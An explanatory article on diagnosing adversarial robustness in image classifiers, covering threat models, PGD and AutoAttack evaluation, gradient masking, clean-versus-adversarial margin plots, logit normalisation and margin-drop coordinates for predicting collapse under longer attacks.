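# Diagnostics for adversarial robustness and local smoothness in image classifiers

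## What robustness diagnostics measure and why one score is not enough

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as cat, truck or aeroplane. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which can be accurate on ordinary photographs yet change their answer when someone deliberately makes small changes to the pixel values. A picture altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep the right answer under such changes, and robustness diagnostics are the plots and statistics researchers use to assess it.

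Accuracy on ordinary images is a poor guide to adversarial robustness. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, describe a network that correctly labels 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy drops to 0% when an attacker may shift every pixel value by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, a change that people often cannot see. Networks trained to resist such changes do much better. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench reaches 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% under attack at the same limit.

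Accuracy under attack is measured by searching for adversarial examples, and that search can fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier's quality. A single percentage does not show why the search failed.

### From pixels to a decision

A classifier turns the pixel values of an image into one raw score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the largest logit. The softmax function converts logits z into probabilities p by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials: pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck become probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Training usually lowers the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the true class's probability. If the image shows a cat, the loss in this example is 0.17.

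Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves the prediction unchanged, since cat still has the largest logit, but it raises the probability of cat to within about two billionths of 1. Any measurement that uses logits or probabilities therefore depends partly on a scale that does not affect the classifier's decisions.

### The threat model and the size of a change

An evaluation has to begin by limiting what the attacker may do, because no classifier could withstand an attacker who can replace the whole image. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be to cause any wrong answer (an untargeted attack) or a particular one (a targeted attack). For images, "threat model" often means the capabilities alone, which are the set of changes the attacker may make, usually all changes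 up to a set size. This maximum size is called the perturbation radius, ε, and is measured with a norm.

A toy task from *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) shows how the two common norms work. Each image contains either a vertical or a horizontal line. Line pixels have the value 1 and background pixels 0, but a small constant is added to every pixel in vertical-line images and subtracted from every pixel in horizontal-line images. In a two-by-two image with a constant of 0.05, a vertical line gives two pixels of 1.05 and two of 0.05. A simple classifier halves the sum of the four pixel values, subtracts 1, and outputs "vertical" if the result is positive. It scores every vertical image at +0.1 and every horizontal image at −0.1, so it makes no errors, although its score depends only on brightness and the line's direction has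 no effect on it.

Lowering all four pixels by 0.05 brings the score to exactly zero, and any further darkening changes the classifier's answer. The ℓ∞ norm of this change is the largest change to any one pixel, 0.05. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, 0.1. Lowering a single pixel by 0.2 would have the same effect on the score, but that change measures 0.2 in both norms. An ℓ∞ limit lets every pixel change by the full radius at once, whereas an ℓ2 limit restricts the combined change across all pixels.

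Perturbation radii in different norms can't be compared directly. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ norm of 8/255 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74. RobustBench's ℓ2 track limits perturbations to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5.

### How an attack searches

The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) presents it as the strongest attack that uses only gradients. Under an ℓ∞ limit, PGD works as follows.

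1. Start from the clean image, or from a random point within the perturbation radius.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel must move to make the loss larger.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
4. Project: bring any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value back to the limit, and keep all values within the legal brightness range.
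5. Repeat for a set number of steps, then perhaps restart from another random point.

Each round replaces x with Π(x + α · sign(∇L)), where L is the loss and Π is the projection. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step of length ε.

Suppose an attack on the two-by-two image uses ε = 0.06 and α = 0.02, starts from the clean image and ignores the brightness limits. Each step darkens all four pixels by 0.02 and lowers the score by 0.04, so the score falls from 0.10 to 0.06, then 0.02, then −0.02, and the third step changes the classification. An evaluator who stopped after two steps would record the image as robust, even though there is an adversarial example within the permitted radius.

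PGD is also used in training. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training attacks the training images with PGD and adjusts the network to lower its loss on the perturbed images. TRADES, a later method, balances accuracy on clean images against a penalty for divergence between the network's predictions on clean and perturbed images.

PGD needs the network's gradients, so it is a white-box attack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model and its parameters. A black-box attacker sees at most the outputs. Square Attack, for example, tries random changes and uses the model's scores, but no gradients, to decide which to keep. Evaluators generally assume the white-box case, on the long-standing security principle that a defence should not depend on the secrecy of its design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) sets a lower minimum, that the attacker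 should know the architecture and the training algorithm and be able to query the model. White-box attacks can be much harder to withstand than black-box ones. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attacks and more than 64% against black-box attacks.

In principle, a model that withstands every white-box attack also withstands every black-box attack, because a white-box attacker can do anything a black-box attacker can. But when gradients are misleading, a black-box random search may succeed where a white-box attack such as PGD fails. This is one reason Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined three gradient-based attacks with Square Attack, a random search, to make AutoAttack, the standard test behind RobustBench.

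### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

True robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the classifier is right on the clean image and on every image within the perturbation radius. Evaluators cannot check every such image, so they run an attack and report the share of test images that the classifier still gets right. An attack that succeeds produces an adversarial example, but one may still exist when the attack fails. The reported figure is therefore at least as high as the true one, which is why Salvatore and colleagues treat even an AutoAttack result as an upper bound.

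Reported robust accuracy has often been far too high. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic defended models from recent papers and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For one CIFAR-10 defence, robust accuracy fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%.

Some evidence suggests that PGD usually misses little. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They acknowledged that an isolated point with a far higher loss could still exist. Their experiment also measured loss, whereas an evaluator cares about misclassification. Suppose a classifier assigns one perturbed image a probability of 0.40 for the true class and 0.30 for each of two others, and assigns a second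 perturbed image 0.45 for the true class and 0.50 for a rival. The first image has the higher loss, 0.92 against 0.80, but only the second is an adversarial example. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that common attacks overestimate robustness because of this mismatch between the loss they maximize and the classification error.

Certification methods prove that no change within a certain distance of a given image, called the certified radius, alters the prediction. The share of images that are correctly classified and have a certified radius of at least ε is a lower bound on true robust accuracy. Jung and Szyller (2026) point out in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* that a single counterexample refutes a certificate, whereas another adversarial example doesn't contradict a reported accuracy that already allows for failures.

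Jung and Szyller also object that robust accuracy is an average, so a score of 90% at some radius gives no information about the images that are easiest to attack. To find very weak points, they mislabelled 1% of the training images, choosing ones likely to lie near a boundary, and applied adversarial training. A targeted attack then restored the original label on 91.10% of the images whose false label the network had learned. The conventional attack success rate on that network was 36.82%. Mislabelled images are an artificial case, so the 91.10% figure does not estimate the risk to natural images, but the gap between the two rates is a good reason to look at images individually.

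### Two margins and the slope between them

The logit margin and the boundary distance are two natural measures of how safe a prediction is for a single image. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. It is 2 for the cat with logits 4, 2 and 1, and negative when the classifier is wrong. The boundary distance is the size of the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted class. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo et al., 2024) calls this distance the input margin.

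Computing the logit margin takes one run of the network, whereas the exact distance to the decision boundary is generally infeasible to compute for deep networks. An attack that finds an adversarial example gives only an upper bound on that distance. The margin and the distance also have different units, so multiplying the line classifier's score by ten raises its margin on the vertical image from 0.1 to 1 but leaves the boundary at an ℓ2 distance of 0.1.

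A model is locally smooth around an image if its output changes little when the input moves a short way from that image. The local Lipschitz constant, L, is the largest ratio of output change to input change within a small region, so a smoother model has a lower L. L connects smoothness to robustness because, if the logit margin m can change by at most L per unit of distance, it cannot reach zero before the input has moved by m/L. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) takes this ratio from earlier work as a provably safe ℓ2 radius, which holds as long as L covers the whole region in question.

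A smooth model can be less robust than a steep one, because robustness also depends on the logit margin at the image. In a one-dimensional example, a smooth model has a margin of 0.01 at the image, and the margin falls by 0.5 per unit of distance. It reaches zero, which marks the decision boundary, at a distance of 0.02. A steep model's margin starts at 10 and falls by 50 per unit, so it reaches zero at 0.2. The smooth model is a hundred times flatter, but its boundary is ten times closer. A perturbation of size ε = 0.1 can therefore change the smooth model's prediction but not the steep model's.

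The ratio m/L can be far from the true boundary distance, because a steep curve may rise or wiggle without crossing zero. Ngnawé and colleagues conclude that, even when the slope is bounded, an image farther from the boundary can have a smaller logit margin than one closer to it.

A curve can also stay flat at 5 until a distance of 0.03 and then fall to −5 by 0.04. The slope at the image is zero, so a gradient computed there gives an attack no direction to follow. Yet the model becomes extremely steep within a radius of 0.05. A smoothness figure therefore means little unless the evaluator also states the region it covers.

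### The failures an evaluator wants to tell apart

A low robust accuracy has a simple reading, but a high one may have several causes, and each calls for a different response.

- The boundary really is close. The attack has found genuine adversarial examples, as with the CIFAR-10 network at 0%, and no change to the evaluation will improve the result.
- The attack did not converge. The run ended while the loss was still climbing, or the steps were too long and the search bounced around a peak. Step counts are a poor safeguard: Croce and Hein ran a version of PGD for 1,000 iterations at seven fixed step sizes, and its loss tended to level off below the value that their self-adjusting version reached.
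- The model masks its gradients. Adversarial examples exist within the radius, but the gradients do not lead to them. Very large logits are enough to cause this, because the true class's probability rounds to 1 and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero; one sign is a black-box attack that beats a white-box one.
- The attack budget is too small. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, attacked networks built on 42 pretrained image encoders. With one of them, ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the correctly classified images survived 10 steps of PGD and 8.4% survived 200, while another, DINO ViT-S/16, lost only 2.0 points. The longer attack raised the computing time for the whole set from 2.15 to 41.03 GPU-hours, which explains the temptation to stop early. This failure overlaps with poor convergence, but a run can also converge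 fully on a poor peak, and then only restarts or other attacks will do better.
- The threat lies outside the tested set. Carlini and colleagues warn that robustness to norm-limited changes does not imply robustness to more realistic threats, although they think a model that fails the norm-limited test will almost certainly fail the realistic one. Even among norms, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, note that a model may resist small changes spread over the whole image and be much weaker against changes to a few pixels. The radius matters as well: when they moved it away from the RobustBench setting, 17 CIFAR-10 defences shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking.

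## Plotting clean margins against adversarial margins

Robust accuracy records only whether the network classifies each attacked image correctly. A scatter plot of margins also shows how far the attack moved the margin and how much margin is left. Each test image is one point, with its clean margin (the logit margin on the original image) on the horizontal axis and its adversarial margin (the logit margin on the image the attack returns) on the vertical axis. The plot needs only two extra runs of the network per image, a negligible amount of computation compared with the attack, so an evaluator can draw it before any other diagnostic.

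### Making the plot

1. Fix the threat model and the attack, and switch off any randomness that the network uses only in training.
2. Run the network on every clean test image and record the margin with its sign.
3. Attack every image, including those the network already gets wrong, and save the perturbed images themselves.
4. Check that each saved image lies within the perturbation radius, run the network on it, and compute the margin again for the same true label.
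5. Plot one point per image. Add a vertical line where the clean margin is zero, a horizontal line where the adversarial margin is zero, and the diagonal where the two margins are equal.

The share of points to the right of the vertical line is the clean accuracy, and the share in the upper right quadrant is the robust accuracy. If either differs from the value the evaluation code printed, either the plotting code or the evaluation code has a bug.

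The margin has to use the true label. Ngnawé and colleagues want to flag risky predictions on unlabeled images, so they subtract the second-largest logit from the largest, regardless of which class is correct. That difference is never negative, so it doesn't distinguish confident mistakes from confident correct answers.

### Attack settings that change the picture

PGD is usually used to increase the cross-entropy loss, but this loss can rise without bringing an image closer to misclassification, and the margin may even grow. Suppose an attack changes the probabilities of the true class, a rival and a third class from 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 to 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30. The loss rises from 0.69 to 0.92, but the margin, which here is the logarithm of the ratio of the two largest probabilities, also rises, from 0.11 to 0.29.

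The Carlini–Wagner (CW) loss avoids this problem because it is the margin with its sign reversed. Croce and Hein compared it with cross-entropy and with their own difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss, which divides the CW loss by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. When they ran their self-adjusting version of PGD on 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with CW and 48.53% with DLR. About five images in a hundred would therefore appear above the horizontal line only because the attack used cross-entropy.

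The evaluator also has to decide which image the attack returns. PGD can pass through a damaging image and finish on a milder one, so returning the last image may understate the harm. Huang and colleagues pool the final images from all restarts with the result of a single full-length step, and keep whichever lowers the margin most. Adding the unchanged image to such a pool would guarantee that no point lies above the diagonal, but it would also hide cases where the attack raised the margin, which are a useful warning, so the raw result is worth plotting first. If an attack stops at the first wrong answer, its successes lie just below the horizontal line, and their distance below it is uninformative.

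The margin can be measured against all other classes or against one fixed competitor. Huang and colleagues track only the gap between the true class and the class that comes second on the clean image, which can miss a failure. Suppose an image of a cat has logits of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, and an attack changes them to 2, 1.5 and 2.5. The gap between cat and dog is still +0.5, but the classifier now predicts "truck", and the all-class margin is −0.5. When they repeated their analysis with all classes, their models ranked almost exactly as before, so the choice may matter little for comparing models. It does matter for the scatter plot, because only the all-class margin is negative exactly when the prediction is wrong.

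### Reading the regions

When a working attack is run on a fairly robust model, many points fall in the upper right quadrant, below the diagonal. The network classifies these images correctly both before and after the attack, but the attack reduces their margin.

Points in the lower right quadrant represent images that the network classifies correctly before the attack and misclassifies after it. Each is a proven failure, because anyone with the model can check the perturbed image. A better attack may move such a point further down, but it can't make the network robust on that image.

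Points to the left of the vertical line are images the model misclassified before the attack. They count as errors in both clean and robust accuracy, whatever their adversarial margin. Most fall in the lower left quadrant. A point in the upper left is an image that the attack accidentally moved into the correct class, and a script that checks only the perturbed images will wrongly count it as robust.

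A point on the diagonal has the same margin before and after the attack. The model may be flat around that image, or the attack may have failed, for instance because the gradient was zero and PGD never moved. To tell which, the evaluator has to attack the image again with a different loss or a gradient-free method and see whether the margin falls.

A point above the diagonal means the attack raised the margin, which is worse than leaving the image unchanged. The clean image is within the perturbation radius, so the lowest margin in that radius cannot exceed the clean margin. A few such points near the origin may come from the mismatch between cross-entropy and margin. Many of them suggest a broken attack, perhaps one whose steps are too long or whose random starting points don't lead to lower margins, and any robust accuracy from that run is unreliable.

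### Five images

The table gives margins for five test images under one attack.

| Image | Clean margin | Adversarial margin | Drop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | survives |
| B | 3.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | broken |
| C | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | survives |
| D | −0.5 | −2.0 | 1.5 | wrong from the start |
| E | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | survives |

Four clean margins are positive, so clean accuracy is 4/5. A, C and E stay positive after the attack, so robust accuracy is 3/5.

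C and E may not withstand a better attack. C has a margin of only 0.2 left after the attack removed 0.4, so an attack that removed 0.6 would bring it to zero. E has the largest adversarial margin of the five images, but the attack removed only 2% of its clean margin, compared with 38% for A and more than 100% for B. If the attack simply stalled on E, the true adversarial margin could be anywhere below 4.9. The evidence of robustness is strongest for A, since the attack clearly had an effect and still left a margin of 2.5, but this doesn't prove that A is safe. If a better attack succeeded on both C and E, robust accuracy would drop to 1/5.

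The average adversarial margin is +0.92, even though the model gets two of the five images wrong. Average loss can mislead in a similar way. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), the mean loss over a 20-step attack was similar for models with different degrees of adversarial training, but the step at which each image first failed clearly separated them. An evaluator can add this information to the scatter plot by colouring each point by the step at which its image first failed.

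### What happens when the logits grow

Multiplying every logit by ten turns the five pairs into (40, 25), (30, −10), (6, 2), (−5, −20) and (50, 49). The plot stretches tenfold in both directions, but no point crosses a line, so clean accuracy is still 4/5 and robust accuracy 3/5. However, scaling can change which points fall below a fixed nonzero threshold. A rule that treats adversarial margins below 0.5 as fragile would include C before the scaling, when its margin is 0.2, but not afterwards, when it is 2.

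This holds for a fixed set of perturbed images. A fresh attack may return different ones, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss depends on the scale:

∇CE = (p_y − 1)∇z_y + Σ p_i ∇z_i,

where y is the true class and the sum runs over the others. Had the factor been 100, B's clean margin would be 300, enough for the gradient to round to zero, and PGD starting from the clean image would return B unchanged. Robust accuracy would rise to 4/5 although the classifier's decisions had not changed at all. Croce and Hein saw this in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Nearly every entry of its gradient was zero until they divided the logits by a constant, after which ordinary PGD gave a much more accurate estimate.

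Logits can also be too small for a cross-entropy attack to work well. GAIRAT, a form of adversarial training, gives extra weight to training images that PGD can break in few steps. A GAIRAT network on CIFAR-10 kept 53.76% accuracy under 20-step PGD. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Masi and colleagues, 2021) multiplied the logits by ten during the attack only, and accuracy fell to 43.89%. The paper attributes the difference to a subtle form of gradient masking.

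The gradient formula suggests a more specific reason, which is that each wrong class contributes to the gradient in proportion to its probability. With logits of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the two wrong classes have probabilities of 0.32 and 0.29, so the attack pushes towards both almost equally. Multiplying the logits by ten changes these probabilities to 0.11 and 0.04, and the attack concentrates on the more probable one. The same multiplication weakened the attack on a model with ordinary adversarial training, whose accuracy under attack rose from 46.73% to 52.61%. No single factor suits every model, so an evaluator who uses cross-entropy should try several and then compute all margins on the original scale. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) avoids the problem with an attack that follows the gradients of logit differences, and proves that rescaling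 or shifting the logits does not change the attack's result.

Some defences deliberately change the scale of the logits. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) multiplies them by a random positive number, which preserves the prediction but makes the scores fluctuate, confusing attackers who can see only the outputs. This would also distort the scatter plot. If the random factor were 1 on A's clean image and 2 on its perturbed image, A would move from (4.0, 2.5) to (4.0, 5.0), above the diagonal, solely because of the scaling. Margins for such a model should come from the logits before the random scaling.

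### Choosing a normalisation

Comparing models requires a measure that does not depend on the scale of their logits. The table shows four measures for the cat image, computed with logits of 4, 2 and 1 and again with those logits multiplied by ten.

| Measure | Original logits | Logits × 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw margin | 2 | 20 |
| Difference between the two largest probabilities | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Margin ÷ gap between largest and third-largest logit | 0.67 | 0.67 |
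| Margin ÷ standard deviation of the logits | 1.60 | 1.60 |

Computing the margin from probabilities keeps it between −1 and 1, but it still depends on the scale of the logits, and all confident predictions end up close to 1. Dividing the logit margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits, as in the DLR loss, removes the dependence on scale. Dividing by the standard deviation of the image's logits does the same, apart from the effect of a small constant that prevents division by zero. *ExGrad* (2026) uses this standard deviation in a method for adversarial training.

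Both of these divisors vary from image to image, so a point's position relative to the diagonal no longer shows whether the attack reduced the raw margin. Suppose an attack changes the cat image's logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 3, 1.5 and 1.4. The raw margin falls from 2 to 1.5, but the DLR-style ratio rises from 0.67 to 0.94, and the ratio to the standard deviation rises from 1.60 to 2.05. The raw margins would put the point below the diagonal, but both ratios put it above, because the attack shrank each divisor by a larger proportion than the margin.

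Ngnawé and colleagues use a geometric alternative, dividing the gap between two logits by the distance between the two classes' weight vectors in the network's last layer. This gives the distance to the boundary in the space of the network's internal features. Scaling the last layer doesn't change this distance, but scaling the features does. Doubling the features and halving the final weights doubles the distance while leaving the logits the same.

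Huang and colleagues divide margins by the largest drop in margin that the gradient at the clean image predicts within the radius. This cancels the logit scale, and if the model were exactly linear, an image with a normalized clean margin above 1 would stay correctly classified under any perturbation within the radius. They exclude images with a zero gradient, for which the ratio is undefined, but these are the images on which a gradient attack is most likely to have failed.

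The safest way to scale the scatter plot is to divide both coordinates of every point by one constant per model, such as the median size of that model's clean margins. In the five-image example, the constant is 3.0, and A moves to (1.33, 0.83). Every point stays in the same region, the diagonal still marks equal clean and adversarial margins, and multiplying the logits by ten doesn't change the plot.

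### What margin histograms have shown

A histogram of clean or adversarial margins alone loses the pairing between clean and attacked images but makes it easier to compare several models. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, trained the same architecture on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. The standard networks reached 94.5% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack, and the adversarially trained ones reached 74.0% and 41.5%. The adversarially trained networks had smaller maximum logits and smaller gaps between the largest and second-largest logits. The distribution of these gaps peaked at zero, with few above five.

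An evaluator who ranked these models by clean margin would therefore choose the wrong one. Within an adversarially trained network, however, images with large clean margins were much more likely to stay correctly classified under attack. In the standard networks, a large clean margin gave no protection. On a scatter plot, the standard network's points would spread far to the right and all lie below the horizontal line, while the robust network's points would cluster nearer the origin, with many above the line.

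Small gaps are not enough to make a network robust. Seguin and colleagues also trained new networks to copy a robust network's logits on clean images, which gave 30.4% accuracy under attack. They then kept the robust network's logit values for each image but assigned them to classes according to a standard network's ranking. Accuracy under attack fell to 0%, although the gaps in the training targets were identical.

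Forcing margins up may also achieve little. In *Notes on Margin Training and Margin p-Values for Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, Kesidis, Miller and Xiang (2019) trained one CIFAR-10 network until every training image had a margin of at least 50, and another until every margin reached 150. Clean test accuracy was 85.49% for the first and 85.37% for the second. Accuracy on images perturbed with FGSM was 10.08% for both, against 6.02% for a network trained with cross-entropy. Tripling the margin made almost no difference, as one would expect if the network met the higher target mainly by scaling up its outputs. The attack on the two margin-trained networks was weak because it reused perturbations computed on the cross-entropy network, so 10.08% probably overstates their robustness.

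A histogram of adversarial margins can show structure that the average margin does not. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) plots these histograms for perturbed CIFAR-10 training images. Ordinary adversarial training produced two peaks, one of easy images with large margins and one of difficult images with margins near zero. GAIRAT and three other methods that focus on difficult images produced a single sharp peak near zero. These methods had lowered the margins of the easy images without raising those of the difficult ones.

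Most of the four methods looked better than ordinary adversarial training under PGD, but all were worse under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10 with the smaller of two architectures, ordinary adversarial training kept 48.0% accuracy and GAIRAT 37.7%. The histograms were consistent with the AutoAttack results. Kanai and colleagues then switched to a loss that pushes harder on the images with the smallest margins, and robust accuracy rose to 49.4%. This is some evidence that margins affect robustness, though the gain is modest.

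Robust models do not always show two distinct peaks. With TRADES, the peaks lay close together. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, they were visible halfway through training but had merged by the end. Training images can also make a model look better than it is. Seguin and colleagues found that late in adversarial training, the maximum logits became large on training images, while the test images kept a skewed distribution. An evaluator should draw the histogram from test images and examine the images in any peak near zero.

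### Predictions that are correct but fragile

Survivors just above the horizontal line fit what *FragileFlow* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls correct but fragile predictions, where the right class still leads under perturbation but a wrong one is close to overtaking it. The paper gives each image a weight of σ((γ − m)/κ), where m is the margin after perturbation, γ is a safety buffer, κ sets how sharp the cut-off is, and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With γ = 0.5 and κ = 0.1, image C from the example gets a weight of 0.95, the misclassified images B and D get almost exactly 1, and A and E get almost 0. The buffer therefore catches C but misses E, whose margin stayed large because the attack stalled.

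Because raw margins differ between models, Li and colleagues set the buffer at a percentile of the margins on separate perturbed images, trying the 10th, 25th and 50th. They also record which wrong classes gain probability inside the buffer. Training to reduce these gains improved accuracy on the worst-performing class under perturbation in most of their image and language experiments, without reducing clean accuracy. Colouring the points on the scatter plot by their strongest rival class would show whether the fragile images are all most likely to be mistaken for the same class.

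Ngnawé and colleagues try to find vulnerable images from the clean margin instead of running an attack. They tested 19 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models, setting each model's threshold to catch 95% of the images that an attack could break within 8/255. For 17 of the models, the threshold also flagged between 13% and 33% of the robust images. For the other two, it flagged more than 80%, which makes the warning nearly useless. The clean margin is therefore a useful low-compute filter only after an evaluator has checked it against attacks on the same model. *Margin-Consistent Deep Subtyping of Invasive Lung Adenocarcinoma via Perturbation Fidelity* (2026), which applies the idea to microscope images of lung tumours, adds that distance to the boundary has little interpretive value in models without adversarial training.

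### Failures the plot cannot rule out

Like robust accuracy, each vertical coordinate is only an upper bound, in this case on the lowest margin within the perturbation radius. For GAIRAT, for example, a plot from the original PGD attack would have placed about a tenth of all test images above the horizontal line even though the rescaled attack could push them below it. Points below the diagonal don't prove that the attack found the lowest margins either, since it can lower every margin moderately and still miss an image with a much lower margin elsewhere within the radius.

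The points also describe a single threat model. At a larger radius, the true lowest margin can only stay the same or fall, because the larger set of changes contains the smaller one, but the plot does not show how quickly it falls. An ℓ∞ plot at 8/255 gives no bound on the margin after a rotation or a sticker over one corner of the image, because the attack never searched those changes.

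## Predicting whether a stronger attack will break the survivors

An image that survives a short attack may fail a longer one. Running the longer attack on every model would show which images fail, but it takes a lot of compute, and broad comparisons of pretrained networks often use short attacks. Huang and colleagues give the example of *Battle of the Backbones* (2023), a large comparison that used 20-step PGD to test robustness on ImageNet.

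Huang and colleagues tried to predict, from the records of the short attack, which models would do much worse under a longer one. The margin plot shows how much margin each surviving image has left, but not how the attack reduced it to that level. Their "margin-drop coordinates" split the drop in margin into three parts, and one of these, drift, was a fairly good predictor.

### From four measurements to three coordinates

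The method covers only images that the model classifies correctly before the attack. For each one, the evaluator records four quantities.

- The clean margin, M, is the true class's logit minus that of the clean image's runner-up, which remains the fixed competitor throughout.
- The first-order scale, L, is the largest drop in margin that the gradient at the clean image predicts within the perturbation radius.
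- The one-step drop, D₁, is the actual fall in margin when the image moves the full radius in the direction that the gradient indicates.
- The iterative drop, Dₖ, is the largest fall that either k-step PGD or the single step achieves.

If the margin were a linear function of the pixels with gradient g, a change δ would alter it by g · δ. Under an ℓ2 limit, the most damaging change points directly against g, and it lowers the margin by ε times the ℓ2 norm of g. Under an ℓ∞ limit, it moves every pixel by ε against the sign of that pixel's gradient, and the drop is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, which is its ℓ1 norm. In general,

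L = ε‖g‖_q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1 for an ℓp limit.

The q-norm is the dual of the norm that limits the attack. For example, if the gradient has an ℓ2 norm of 8 and the radius is 0.25, then L = 2.0.

Dividing by L turns the measurements into three coordinates:

- slack, λ = M / L
- shortfall, κ = (L − D₁) / L
- drift, ρ = (Dₖ − D₁) / L

Slack is the clean margin divided by the predicted drop. Shortfall is the fraction of the predicted drop that the single step did not produce. It is negative when the step caused a larger drop than predicted, as happened for 7% of the images in the study. Drift is how much further the iterative attack lowered the margin than the single step did. It can't be negative, because the single step is among the candidates for Dₖ.

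The margin left after the attack is M − Dₖ. Adding and subtracting L and D₁ gives

M − Dₖ = M − L + (L − D₁) − (Dₖ − D₁),

and dividing by L gives

m = λ + κ − 1 − ρ.

L is positive, so m has the same sign as the remaining margin. The image survives exactly when m is above zero, at least against its original runner-up.

Here is one image under a 10-step and a 200-step attack.

| Quantity | 10 steps | 200 steps |
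|---|---|---|
| Clean margin, M | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| First-order scale, L | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One-step drop, D₁ | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Iterative drop, Dₖ | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Slack, λ | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Shortfall, κ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Drift, ρ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Normalized remaining margin, m | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The image survives 10 steps and fails at 200. Slack and shortfall depend only on the clean image and the single step, so only drift can change as the attack gets longer. Between 10 and 200 steps, this image's drift rose by 0.4, which was more than the 0.2 it had to spare.

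Huang and colleagues saved the 10-step perturbations for 100 images on each of six networks and split each perturbation into parts parallel and perpendicular to the initial gradient. Ranking the images by the drop due to the perpendicular part gave almost the same order as ranking them by drift. Drift therefore largely measures how much the attack gained by turning away from its initial direction. If turning already helps within 10 steps, the path to low margins is probably curved, and a short attack is unlikely to have followed it to the end. That would explain why drift measured early can predict later failures.

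### The 42-encoder study

An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numerical features, and a small classifier called the head computes the logits from those features. Huang and colleagues took 42 pretrained encoders, kept their weights fixed, and trained a linear head for each on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The pool included convolutional networks, vision transformers, and encoders trained without labels or on pairs of images and captions.

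All attacks used the same 994 test images for every encoder, at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25. The short attack ran PGD for 10 steps, with five restarts at each of two step sizes, and the long attack ran it for 200 steps with the same restarts. Survival is the share of correctly classified images whose margin stays positive. Cross-budget collapse is the drop in an encoder's survival, in percentage points, from the 10-step attack to the 200-step attack.

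The table shows eight of the encoders, ordered by median drift in the short attack. ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, had the largest drop in survival of the eight, from 60.1% to 8.4%.

| Encoder | Median drift at 10 steps | Collapse by 200 steps (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO ViT-S/16 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.18 | 3.4 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | 0.41 | 11.4 |
| DeiT3 ViT-B/16 | 0.43 | 15.5 |
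| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 0.57 | 30.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.68 | 51.7 |
| Swin-B | 0.94 | 45.4 |

Only the last two are out of order. Across all 42 encoders, median drift and collapse had a Spearman correlation of +0.811, on a scale from −1 (reversed rankings) to +1 (identical rankings). Survival under the short attack had a correlation of −0.006 with collapse, so a high score after 10 steps did not indicate that the score would hold.

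Survival and collapse could still be related despite the near-zero correlation, because Spearman correlation detects only relationships that consistently rise or consistently fall. An encoder with 15% survival can lose at most 15 percentage points, and one with very high survival may be robust, so the largest collapses may well occur in the middle of the range. The limit on how far survival can fall also affects the result for drift. When Huang and colleagues removed this limit by measuring the share of short-attack survivors that the long attack broke, the correlation with drift fell to +0.669, which is still substantial.

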